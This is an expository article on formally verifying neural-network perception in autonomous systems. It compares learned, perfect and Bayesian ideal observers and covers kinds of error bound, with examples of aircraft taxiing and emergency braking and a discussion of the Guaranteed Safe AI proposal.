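# Formal verification of neural-network perception and the gap between ideal and learned observers

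## The parts of a perception system and what verification means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to control systems whose parts they can describe with equations. It is much harder to apply to a car, aircraft or robot that relies on a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from written rules. Such networks now do much of the perception in these machines, turning camera images into information that a control program can use, such as the distance to the car in front.

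The control program is often easier to verify than the perception network. An engineer can prove that the program brakes in time if it receives the true distance. In practice it receives the network's estimate, which is usually close but occasionally far off, and which differs between rain and sunshine. Formal verification of neural-network perception tries to address the gap between the estimate and the true distance, either by proving limits on the network's error or by working out how much error the rest of the system can tolerate.

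### The loop

The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into four parts. The sensor, here a camera, produces an image of the scene. The perception network estimates the system's situation from the image. The controller turns the estimate into a command, such as a steering angle. The dynamics are the physics of how the command changes the vehicle's real position and speed. The camera then takes another image from the vehicle's new position, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop.

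The state $s$ consists of the facts about the world that matter to the task, and the environment conditions $e$ are everything else that changes the image, such as light, weather and surface texture. The division between them depends on the task. For an aircraft that has to keep to the middle of a runway, the sideways distance from the centreline is part of the state. The distance travelled along the runway is a condition, because it doesn't matter to the task but does change which painted dashes appear in the image. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) rely on domain experts to name the most influential conditions, so the proof does not cover any condition the experts forget.

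The camera is a function $c$ that produces the image $z = c(s, e)$, and the network is a function $p$ applied to that image. Taken together they form the learned observer:

$$h(s, e) = p(c(s, e)).$$

The perfect observer $h^*$ is an imagined component that outputs the true value of the estimated quantity in every state. It takes no $e$, because the true distance to an obstacle is the same in fog as in sunlight. It need not return the whole state either: if the controller uses only the distance, $h^*(s)$ is the distance and drops the rest. (The "ideal observer" of statistics is something else, a best possible guesser that has only the image and can still be wrong.) With $g$ for the controller and $f$ for the dynamics, one turn of the loop is

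$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ g(h(s_t, e_t))).$$

Researchers differ on whether $e$ can change during a run. Miao and colleagues, from whom we take $h$ and $h^*$, hold it fixed. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lets it take a new value at every step. The second assumption is more general because it also allows $e$ to stay constant. But a proof must then cover unrealistic runs too, such as those in which noon turns to dusk and back within a tenth of a second.

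Because of the loop, a network's accuracy on single images also does not determine whether the vehicle is safe. An error in one estimate changes where the vehicle goes, and the network may be less accurate on the next image, taken from there. Repeated errors in one direction do more harm than errors of the same size that alternate in direction.

### Why designers assume a perfect observer

Engineers usually design controllers as if $h^*$ were available. This is partly for convenience, since the state has a few variables with known equations while an image has thousands of pixels. A theorem called the separation principle also supports this approach when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the objective to be minimised is quadratic in the state and the command. In that setting, if the state were known exactly, the best command would be $u = -Ks$ for a certain matrix $K$. With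 only noisy measurements, the best command is $u = -K\hat{s}$, with the same $K$, where $\hat{s}$ is the estimate that a Kalman filter (the standard estimator for such systems) computes from the measurements.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a short proof. It writes the expected cost as a constant that no control policy can change, plus a term in the square of $u + Ks$. When the state $s$ is known, $u = -Ks$ makes the square zero. When only measurements are available, replacing $s$ with its conditional estimate minimizes the expected cost, a substitution engineers call certainty equivalence. They can therefore design the controller as if they knew the state, design the filter separately and join the two.

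A camera followed by a neural network does not meet these conditions. The image is not a linear function of the state, and the size of the network's error can depend on where the vehicle is, which depends on earlier commands. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) claims the decoupling only "in certain cases", and *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) cites Witsenhausen's counterexample, a classic failure outside those cases. When commands affect what later measurements reveal, a good controller has to weigh the immediate cost of a command against the information it brings, and a controller designed for $h^*$ is not designed to do that. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) shows the coupling for nonlinear systems with an identity. The deviation that the controller tries to correct equals the true deviation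 minus the estimation error, so some of its effort goes into correcting a deviation that does not exist. The theorem also concerns average cost, and a controller with the lowest possible average cost can still occasionally leave the runway.

Designers use the two-stage method anyway and, as Miao and colleagues note, commonly assume an observer whose error at least goes to zero over time. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that much of the verification research has concentrated on controllers that receive the exact state, which is a stronger assumption.

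Suppose $R$ is a set of safe states such that $f(s, g(h^*(s)))$ lies in $R$ whenever $s$ does. A system that starts in $R$ and has a perfect observer then stays safe forever. This conclusion no longer follows if $h$ replaces $h^*$. The central question is what one must know about the distance between $h(s, e)$ and $h^*(s)$, and for which states and conditions, for a proof that assumes $h^*$ to hold with $h$.

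A rough calculation suggests that whether an error of a given size is safe depends on the controller, the margin and the direction of the error. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 7.9 m/s², and its controller applies full braking at the last possible moment, about 25 metres from an obstacle. If the observer overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the car brakes 3 metres late and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If the controller had kept a 5-metre margin, the same error would have done no damage. Underestimating the distance by 3 metres would only make the car stop early.

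*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) gives one such answer for linear controllers. If the perception error stays below some $\varepsilon$ throughout a region, the loss in performance compared with perfect perception is also bounded. This guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be no larger than the distance between the region's edge and the farthest point the system would reach with perfect perception, divided by a factor that measures how strongly the control loop amplifies errors. Otherwise, the errors could carry the system out of the region where the error bound holds.

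### What a verifier can conclude

Testing means running the system on a finite number of cases, in a simulator or in the field, and checking each one. In falsification, a program searches for a failing run by picking starting states and conditions that might make the system break its requirement. For instance, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team from Berkeley and Boeing used the tool VerifAI to search a six-dimensional space of scene parameters. Both methods can show that a system is unsafe, but they cannot show that it is safe, because there are always cases that nobody ran.

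A proof has to cover all cases at once, which it does using sets of states. The reachable set at step $k$ contains every state the system can be in after $k$ steps, from any permitted start and under any permitted sequence of conditions. The system is safe up to a given step if none of the reachable sets up to that step contains an unsafe state. Computing these sets exactly is rarely practical with a large network in the loop, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones.

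*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) divides the state space into small rectangular cells. For each cell, a verifier (a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a set of inputs) finds the range of commands the controller might issue, and the method then marks every cell the system could enter next. If no chain of marked cells leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one, every state in the starting cell is safe. If some chain does, the result is inconclusive, because the chain may exist only because the method overestimated which cells the system can enter.

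A method is sound if its "safe" verdicts are never wrong for the model it analyses. It is complete if it also settles every case, either by proving that the requirement holds or by finding a counterexample. The cell method is sound but not complete, so Akinwande and colleagues sort cells into verified, falsified and unresolved. They mark a whole cell falsified when they find one failing run in it, even if it also contains safe states, so that the verified region never includes an unsafe state of the model.

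Reachable sets cover a limited period of time. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, so it has no such limit. The set $R$ above is an example. The algorithm of Cai and colleagues computes reachable sets step by step and stops early if they settle into an invariant set. The result then holds for all later times.

### Aircraft taxiing and emergency braking

Two small systems recur in this research. One is built around TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The system's state consists of the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). The network estimates both from images taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller converts the estimates into a steering angle.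 *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The study's industrial partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and to keep its heading error from exceeding 35 degrees, beyond which it would be hard to manoeuvre.

Many of the proofs concern a much smaller network, TinyTaxiNet. Its images come from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator and show a runway from the wing of a Cessna 208B. Katz and colleagues crop them, convert them to grey and shrink them to 8 by 16 pixels. Writing $y$ for the cross-track error and $\theta$ for the heading error, the dynamics are

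$$y_{t+1} = y_t + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_t,$$

with a taxi speed $v$ of 5 m/s, a distance $L$ of 5 metres between front and back wheels, and a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.05 seconds. The steering angle is $\phi = -0.74\,\hat{y} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$, where the hats mark the network's estimates. The controller computes it once a second and holds it in between. The aircraft must stay on the runway, which means $|y| \le 10$ metres, and it must move towards the centre. The usual starting set allows any position on the runway and a heading error of up to 10 degrees either way.

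In the braking example, a car approaches a stopped obstacle. The state is the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$ of the car, and the car must stop before $d$ reaches zero. In Akinwande and colleagues' setup, a front camera in the driving simulator CARLA produces 32 by 32 pixel images, in grey or in colour, and a perception network estimates $d$ from them. The controller receives the true value of $v$, so the perception network estimates only the distance and $h^*(s) = d$. The controller is also a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning. Twenty times a second it issues a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1, which slows the car at $2.53 + 5.40u$ m/s². The starting distances go up to 60 metres and the starting speeds up to 30 m/s, and from some starting states no controller could stop the car in time.

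### Three obstacles

Mitra and colleagues name three reasons why proofs about such systems are hard to obtain, apart from the sensitivity of networks to slight changes in their surroundings. One is the size of the networks, which can have billions of parameters. By contrast, Cai and colleagues report that the networks in a 2023 competition for verifying neural-network controllers generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers. The number of inputs also makes proofs hard. A grid with 128 divisions for each of the two taxiing variables has 16,384 cells, whereas splitting each of TinyTaxiNet's 128 pixels into only two ranges would give $2^{128}$ cells, a 39-digit number.

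Another obstacle is the lack of a specification, an exact statement of what the network should output for each input. Nobody can define in terms of pixel values which images show a lane marking or, in an example from Cai and colleagues, a car 5 metres ahead. We can require the estimated distance to lie within some $r$ of the true distance, but a program that examines only the network's inputs and outputs cannot check this, because the true distance is not part of the input. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) reports the same difficulty in a real vehicle project and concludes that proof has to be combined with testing.

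The remaining obstacle is the sensor. A proof about $h$ requires a description of $c$, but no formula gives the image that a real camera will record for a given position, light and weather. Researchers have to use a model instead, and a sound method is sound only for that model. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model of the camera and the scene is faithful.

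## What the ideal observer is

An error bound limits how far the learned observer can deviate from a reference, and whether any network could meet the bound depends on the reference chosen. Safety proofs for controllers usually use the perfect observer $h^*$. Some verification researchers compare the network's answer with every true value that could have produced the image. Vision scientists use the Bayesian ideal observer, which makes the best possible guess from the image alone.

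### Three references

The perfect observer is the hardest standard for a network to meet, because $h^*$ depends on the state, while the network receives only an image. If two states with different true distances can produce the same image, the network must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong for at least one of them however much training data it has.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, allow for this. For each image they collect all the true values compatible with it, and they call the result the ground-truth mapping:

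$$T(z) = \{\, h^*(s) : c(s, e) = z \text{ for some permitted } s \text{ and } e \,\}.$$

The error on image $z$ is the distance from the network's answer to the farthest member of this set, $\max_{y \in T(z)} |p(z) - y|$. Probabilities play no part, so a true value that lies behind one such image in a million counts as much as a common one. What does matter is the range of states and conditions the designer permits. If the range takes in worse weather, the sets can only grow. If every $T(z)$ has a single member, a network could in principle equal the perfect observer. (Yang and Rinard's algorithm for bounding this error needs a geometric model of the camera.)

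The Bayesian ideal observer requires more information, namely how probable each state and each set of conditions is. It also requires a loss $\ell(a, y)$, the penalty for answering $a$ when the true value is $y$. Given an image, it picks the answer with the lowest expected loss:

$$b(z) = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(a, h^*(s)) \mid z\,\big].$$

Psychologists use the ideal observer to study human vision. They work out how well anyone could do a task with the information in the stimulus, and they attribute only the gap between that limit and a person's performance to the eye and brain. The same comparison works for a neural network.

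### The error that the image imposes

For an image $z = c(s, e)$, the triangle inequality splits the learned observer's error into two parts:

$$|h(s,e) - h^*(s)| \;\le\; |p(z) - b(z)| + |b(z) - h^*(s)|.$$

Better learning could remove the distance between the network and the Bayesian ideal, $|p(z) - b(z)|$. It cannot remove $|b(z) - h^*(s)|$, which comes from information the image lacks. On a single image the network may happen to land closer to the truth than the ideal does, which is why the formula is an inequality. For squared error the averages add up exactly:

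$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(z) - h^*(s))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(z) - b(z))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(b(z) - h^*(s))^2\big].$$

This works because the squared-loss ideal outputs the mean of the true values given the image. Its errors on identical images therefore average to zero, and the cross term is zero. No network can have a lower average squared error than $b$.

Suppose a foggy image is compatible with two distances, 20 m and 24 m. (A small car at 20 m can look like a larger one at 24 m if the fog hides the road in between.) The two distances are 4 m apart, so every estimator has a worst-case error of at least 2 m on this image. Only an estimate of 22 m achieves this minimum.

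Suppose the true distance to the car is 20 m with probability 0.9 and 24 m with probability 0.1. Under squared loss, the ideal observer's estimate is the mean, $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 24 = 20.4$ m, which is off by 3.6 m whenever the car is at 24 m. Under absolute-error loss, the estimate is 20 m.

| Answer | Largest possible error | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
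| 20 m | 4 m | 1.6 m² | 0.4 m |
| 20.4 m | 3.6 m | 1.44 m² | 0.72 m |
| 22 m | 2 m | 4 m² | 2 m |

Each of the three answers is ideal under one loss, so the ideal observer is undefined until the loss is specified. For the braking car, a designer would choose 20 m because only overestimates are dangerous.

Training with squared error, a common choice for estimating distances, pushes a network towards an estimate of 20.4 m, so a worst-case proof cannot give an error bound below 3.6 m. A differently trained network could get down to 2 m, but no training can reduce the bound further. If the controller tolerates only 1 m of error, the designer has to exclude dense fog from the operating domain, add a radar, combine several consecutive images, or give the controller a larger margin.

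### Measuring the gap where the ideal is known

To compute $b(z)$ one needs the probability of each image given what is in the scene, and nobody has that for a road camera. Researchers in medical imaging can get closer, because they often simulate their images and so choose the probabilities themselves. Their standard task is detection. An image contains background and noise, and it may or may not also contain a faint signal such as a tumour. The ideal observer ranks images by the likelihood ratio

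$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{\Pr(z \mid \text{signal present})}{\Pr(z \mid \text{signal absent})}$$

and reports a signal when the ratio exceeds a threshold. No other observer has a larger area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a random image with the signal gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019) trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, to approximate the ideal observer. They used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A network flexible enough to represent any function would minimise this loss by outputting the exact probability that a signal is present, and that probability ranks images in the same order as $\Lambda$. Ordinary classifier training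 is in this sense an attempt to learn the ideal observer. They started with one convolutional layer and added more until another layer reduced the loss on separate images by less than 1%.

They report the gap as an efficiency. The detectability index $d'$ measures how far apart an observer's scores for the two kinds of image lie, in units of their spread, and the efficiency is

$$\eta = \left(\frac{d'_{\text{network}}}{d'_{\text{ideal}}}\right)^2.$$

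The reason for the square is clearest when the scores follow bell curves. If an observer adds up the evidence from $n$ independent images, its $d'$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so $d'^2$ is proportional to the number of images. An efficiency of 95% means that the ideal observer could match the network's performance on 100 images with only 95 of them.

| Task | How the ideal was obtained | Network's AUC | Linear observer's AUC | Efficiency |
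|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, blank background | exact formula | 0.890 | 0.831 | 99.14% |
| Known signal, random lumpy background | sampling | 0.907 | 0.808 | 94.64% |
| Signal with random place and shape, lumpy background | sampling | 0.853 | 0.508 | 95.14% |
| Known signal, background resembling a mammogram | not available | 0.887 | 0.845 | not available |

The linear observer, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, is a simple baseline. When the signal could be anywhere, it did hardly better than guessing, while the network still came close to the ideal. The efficiencies for the lumpy backgrounds are not precise to two decimals, because each test set had only 200 images per class and the ideal observer's performance was itself estimated. The estimate used Markov-chain Monte Carlo, which draws hundreds of thousands of possible backgrounds to approximate the likelihood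 ratio.

A network can do much worse on other patterns. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, simulated a camera whose only noise is the random arrival of photons, about 300 per pixel. The noise is Poisson-distributed and independent across pixels, so the ideal observer multiplies the pixels' likelihoods. For each pattern and contrast, they trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on 300,000 simulated images to tell the pattern from a uniform grey field, and tested it on 5,000 more. They defined sensitivity as one divided by the contrast needed to reach $d' = 1.5$.

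The network's sensitivity was on average 2.86% below the ideal observer's on regular stripes, 5.87% below on faces and 18.18% below on repetitive textures. The gap was much larger on irregular textures, and Reith and Wandell give it as 2.5-fold, three-fold and five-fold in different parts of the paper. Since $d'$ grows roughly in proportion to contrast here, squaring the sensitivity ratios gives approximate efficiencies of 94% for stripes, 89% for faces, 67% for repetitive textures and, if the gap is three-fold, 11% for irregular textures.

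They also took a striped image and shuffled its pixels into a fixed random order. Shuffling doesn't affect the ideal observer, because a product of likelihoods doesn't depend on the order of the factors. The network's sensitivity, however, was 70% below the ideal and 20% below that of a support vector machine, a much simpler linear classifier. The probable cause is the network's convolutional layers, which reuse the same small filters everywhere. This suits patterns that repeat across the image but wastes information in patterns that don't. The network still matched the ideal observer when a striped patch could appear in any of 16 places, though this uncertainty about position cut the sensitivity of both by about half.

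The result also depends on the network. Two older architectures, VGG-16 and AlexNet, had only half the ideal observer's sensitivity to faces. So a good score on one kind of image is weak evidence that a network uses the information in another kind.

More recent work aims to compute the ideal for harder images. Zhou (2026), in *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks*, starts from the fact that an image $z$ containing a known added signal $q$ is just as probable as $z - q$ would be without the signal. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore

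$$\log \Lambda(z) = \log \Pr{}_0(z - q) - \log \Pr{}_0(z),$$

where $\Pr_0$ is the probability density of signal-free images. This difference equals the total change in $\log \Pr_0$ along the straight line from $z$ to $z - q$. A network that removes noise can supply the slope at each point of the line, since for Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ the slope is the predicted noise divided by $-\sigma^2$. Five points along the line were enough.

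Zhou trained one 17-layer denoising network on 100,000 signal-free backgrounds of 40 by 40 pixels. The network's curve closely matched the ideal observer's curve, as estimated by Monte Carlo, and was well above the best linear observer's. The method needs no retraining when the signal changes, but Zhou tested it on only one task, with a simulated lumpy background, and compared the curves without reporting an efficiency.

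*Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) uses a learned ideal observer to estimate the best detection performance that any image reconstruction method could allow. It applies a convolutional classifier to the raw scanner data, adding layers until detection stops improving. Ideal performance on the raw data is a valid limit because processing the data cannot add information about the signal. But a network may stop improving before it reaches the ideal, as the irregular textures showed, and the estimated limit is then too low.

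These experiments show that the removable part of the error can be nearly zero or very large for the same architecture, depending on the pattern. None of them establishes a safety bound, because efficiency is an average over random images, and a network with 99% efficiency can still make a large error on a particular image.

### Does Bayes error cap certified accuracy?

A classifier, which sorts images into categories, also has an irreducible error. If every mistake costs the same, the Bayesian ideal picks the most probable class $k$, and its error rate is the Bayes error:

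$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \max_k \Pr(k \mid z)\,\big].$$

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use this to explain why certified robust accuracy has improved slowly. This measure is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change to the pixels alters the classification. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, the best published figure rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Both figures are for changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in every pixel.

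Zhang and Sun argue that a robust network must give every image the same label as its neighbours. Near the border between two classes, neighbouring images have different true labels, so the network cannot meet this requirement and label them all correctly. The requirement amounts to blurring the distribution of each class. Blurred classes overlap at least as much as the originals, so the Bayes error of the blurred distribution is never lower. In two synthetic datasets with two-dimensional inputs, it rose from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%.

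The cap on certified accuracy is 100% minus the share of inputs so close to the ideal border that no classifier can be constant around them, and minus the remaining label uncertainty of the other inputs. For the first synthetic dataset, the cap was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10, the cap was 67.49%, which would leave less than five percentage points for improvement over the 2023 record.

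The CIFAR-10 figure is much less reliable than the synthetic one. The argument requires the true distribution of each class, and Zhang and Sun had a formula for it only in the first synthetic dataset. For CIFAR-10 they used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sample image and adds the bumps up. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and samples lie far apart in so many dimensions. Bumps wide enough to join them may make the classes seem to overlap more than they do, which would make the cap too low. The calculation also gives equal weight to every change within the permitted range.

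Another objection is that real classes may be too far apart for small changes to cross the border between them, which would put the cap close to 100%. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that people relabelling CIFAR-10 images disagreed on more than a third of them. This shows that some labels are uncertain, but not how close the classes are in pixel terms. The 67.49% cap is best read as an estimate, and a single network certified above it would refute it.

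*Probabilistic* robustness tolerates a wrong answer on a small fraction of the neighbouring images, so its maximum achievable accuracy is higher than that of strict robustness. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Bayes error still limits this accuracy, but only as much as it would limit strict robust accuracy within a much smaller neighbourhood.

The same reasoning applies to distances. Suppose the network's estimate must lie within $r$ of the true distance, both for the camera's image and for every image within pixel distance $\delta$ of it. Then the estimate on any image must lie within $r$ of every true distance whose camera image is within $\delta$ of that image, so $r$ must be at least half the difference between the largest and smallest of those distances. A larger $\delta$ protects against more disturbances but raises the smallest achievable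 $r$.

### Quantities that no instrument measures

So far $h^*(s)$ has been a number such as a distance, which a laser rangefinder can measure. Many perception networks have to detect whether there is a pedestrian ahead, which no instrument measures. It is unclear whether "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter, a person climbing out of a car, or a reflection in a shop window. Without a definition, the ideal observer is undefined, and so is any bound on the network's error relative to it. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist who works on verified AI, has long emphasized this specification problem. In practice, developers treat human labels of images as the truth.

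In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turn human judgement into a requirement that a program can check. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. They collected 50 image transformations from standard software and kept those that could cause a hazard according to a published checklist for computer vision. After dropping duplicates and transformations that cannot vary continuously, they had eight left, including blur, brightness, frost and JPEG compression. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in the altered images.

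Settings such as "brightness plus 30" affect different pictures differently, so Hu and colleagues needed a common scale for the size of a change. They took an existing measure of visual information fidelity, $\mathrm{VIF}$, which equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original, and defined the visual change as

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}.$$

$\Delta_v$ is zero for changes that people cannot see or that improve the picture. The experiments gave limits for each transformation. For frost, the network's accuracy must not drop as long as $\Delta_v \le 0.84$, and the share of images that keep their original label must not drop as long as $\Delta_v \le 0.91$. The second rule does not require knowing the correct answer, so engineers can apply it to unlabelled images.

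These limits permit changes much larger than the nearly invisible ones that most robustness proofs cover. Hu and colleagues give examples in which people easily recognise a car but ResNet50, a widely used classifier, does not. They tested 13 trained classifiers against the requirements and found failures that existing methods had missed.

The approach is an imperfect substitute for $h^*$. Hu and colleagues test the network on altered images they generate, so a pass is a test result, not a proof. The accuracy rule compares the network with its own performance on unaltered images, so a poor classifier can pass if it is equally poor on frosted ones. People are also not ideal observers. They miss things in fog that a network might detect, so their performance sets a minimum standard for the network, and two people may disagree about what counts as a pedestrian.

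### Guaranteed safe AI

The specification problem becomes more severe when the requirement concerns harm in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches meant to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These approaches combine a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against both. For a car with a camera, the world model would have to include $c$, and with it the appearance of streets in all permitted light and weather. The specification would have to mention pedestrians, or something equally hard to define.

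*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive criticisms. Dickson takes the proposal's advocates to be promising proofs of a zero failure rate for complex software in the physical world, which he considers unattainable. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that this misdescribes the proposal. The specification may include probabilities of harm, so the guarantee is a limit on the failure rate, and the proposal accepts verifiers of varying strength.

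For perception, this reply answers only part of the objection. A limit on the probability of failure requires a probability distribution over states and conditions, and nobody can compute the Bayesian ideal observer for a road camera because that distribution is unknown. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as someone's estimate of how often fog, glare and unusual clothing occur.

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof only for statements that follow from the axioms, which here include the model of the camera. Some defenders also cite the theorem to argue that any safety property that really holds has a formal proof, but it doesn't help determine whether the camera model is right.

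A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible or that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The commenter also saw no point in monitoring a system at runtime if one really had a guarantee. Another commenter largely agreed that the proposed methods are immature but thought parts of the plan could be saved, above all using AI to make ordinary software more secure.

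The first of these claims is too strong. For the small taxiing network, Katz and colleagues computed over-approximations tight enough to prove safety from some starting states, within their model of the images. The remark about monitoring also leaves out that a guarantee holds only while the world fits the model, which a monitor can check. The commenter has a better case where there is no specification. The taxiing proofs concern a position in metres and an angle in degrees, and nobody has written down a comparable $h^*$ for "pedestrian".

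## Kinds of error bound

If $h^*(s)$ is a measurable quantity such as a distance, the learned observer's error in a given state and set of conditions is a single number:

$$\rho(s,e) = |h(s,e) - h^*(s)|.$$

A bound on $\rho$ can apply to one image or to a whole run, and it can hold with certainty or only with some probability. Developers of perception networks mostly report averages, but a safety proof usually needs something stronger.

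### Average error

A bound on the average error has the form

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(s,e)] \le \mu,$$

where the expectation is over the states and conditions the system is likely to meet. It is easy to estimate from labelled images, but a small average can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a network is off by 0.1 m in 990 frames out of 1,000 and by 20 m in the other ten. Its average error is 0.3 m, which looks better than that of a network that is always off by 0.5 m. If the ten bad frames are consecutive and the camera takes 20 frames per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 metres before the estimate recovers.

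An average error of $\mu$ limits how common large errors are. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $\mu/x$ of frames can have an error of $x$ or more, so with an average of 0.3 m, at most 10% of frames can be off by 3 m or more. This limit is weak, and it does not restrict where those frames occur.

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* gives an extreme example in which the average perception error is zero but the system still fails. The state is a single number that grows at every step unless the controller corrects it. Within a certain interval, perception is exact except at one point, where the estimate is zero, so the error averaged over the interval is zero. But a suitable series of tracking commands takes the system to exactly that point. The controller acts as if the state were zero, and the next command pushes the system to the edge of the interval, where the estimate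 is again zero. The state then grows without limit.

### Worst-case bounds

A uniform bound covers every permitted state and condition:

$$\rho(s,e) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } e.$$

Yang and Rinard proved an error limit of 12.66 for a network that estimates a camera's sideways position on a simulated road, on a scale from −40 to 40. The largest error they found by sampling was 9.12, so the smallest valid $\varepsilon$ lies between the two. Getting a uniform bound from samples alone requires an assumption about the images between the samples. For example, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, assume a limit on how fast errors can change near their training data.

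A state-dependent bound lets the limit vary:

$$\rho(s,e) \le \varepsilon(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } e.$$

A uniform bound is the special case in which $\varepsilon(s)$ is constant. The largest value of $\varepsilon(s)$ is always a uniform bound, though often a loose one. Suppose a network's error is at most 5% of the distance to an obstacle, over distances from 0 to 60 m. The uniform bound has to be 3 m because errors can be that large at 60 m, even though the error at 10 m is at most 0.5 m.

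The kind of error bound affects how fast a car may drive. If the estimate is 10 metres, the uniform bound allows true distances from 7 to 13 metres, whereas the state-dependent bound allows only about 9.5 to 10.5. A car that brakes at 7.9 m/s² can stop within 7 metres from a speed of 10.5 m/s, and within 9.5 metres from 12.3 m/s. With the uniform bound, the car has to approach obstacles more slowly than necessary.

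Real errors vary with the state too. According to *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), when robots follow each other by camera, their errors increase significantly near the edge of the field of view. With a single bound, the robots must be as cautious everywhere as they need to be at the edge.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares a single error bound with separate bounds for different regions on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, on a track 1.8 units long. With one bound for the entire track, the widest reachable set spanned 0.939 units, more than half the track. With seven regions, each with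 its own bound, it spanned 0.115. Both results hold with 95% confidence. The seven-region calculation took about five times as long because the tool has to track a reachable set separately in each region it overlaps. More regions do not always produce narrower sets. When the regions were of equal size, going from four to five increased the width of the largest set from 0.230 to 0.520.

A set-valued bound can also treat overestimates and underestimates differently, because it gives a set $M(s)$ of allowed estimates for each state:

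$$h(s,e) \in M(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } e.$$

A state-dependent bound is the special case in which $M(s)$ is the interval from $h^*(s) - \varepsilon(s)$ to $h^*(s) + \varepsilon(s)$. For the braking car, a designer might allow any estimate between $0.8d$ and $1.02d$, so that the estimate can be up to 20% too low but only 2% too high. The tightest symmetric bound that covers this set allows 20% either way, so it also allows dangerous overestimates. Mitra and colleagues consider a single symmetric bound too restrictive when the environment varies a lot, and prefer sets like $M(s)$, which they call perception contracts.

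### Coverage on average and coverage in every state

Without a complete model of the camera, a worst-case bound is often out of reach. Labelled images can support a weaker statement, for instance through conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on held-out data into a bound with a stated probability:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(s,e) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

When a bound treats both the state and the conditions as random, its guarantee is an average over states, which statisticians call marginal coverage. If 5% of frames are foggy, a 95% bound can hold in every clear frame and fail in every foggy one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but for none of those under 25.

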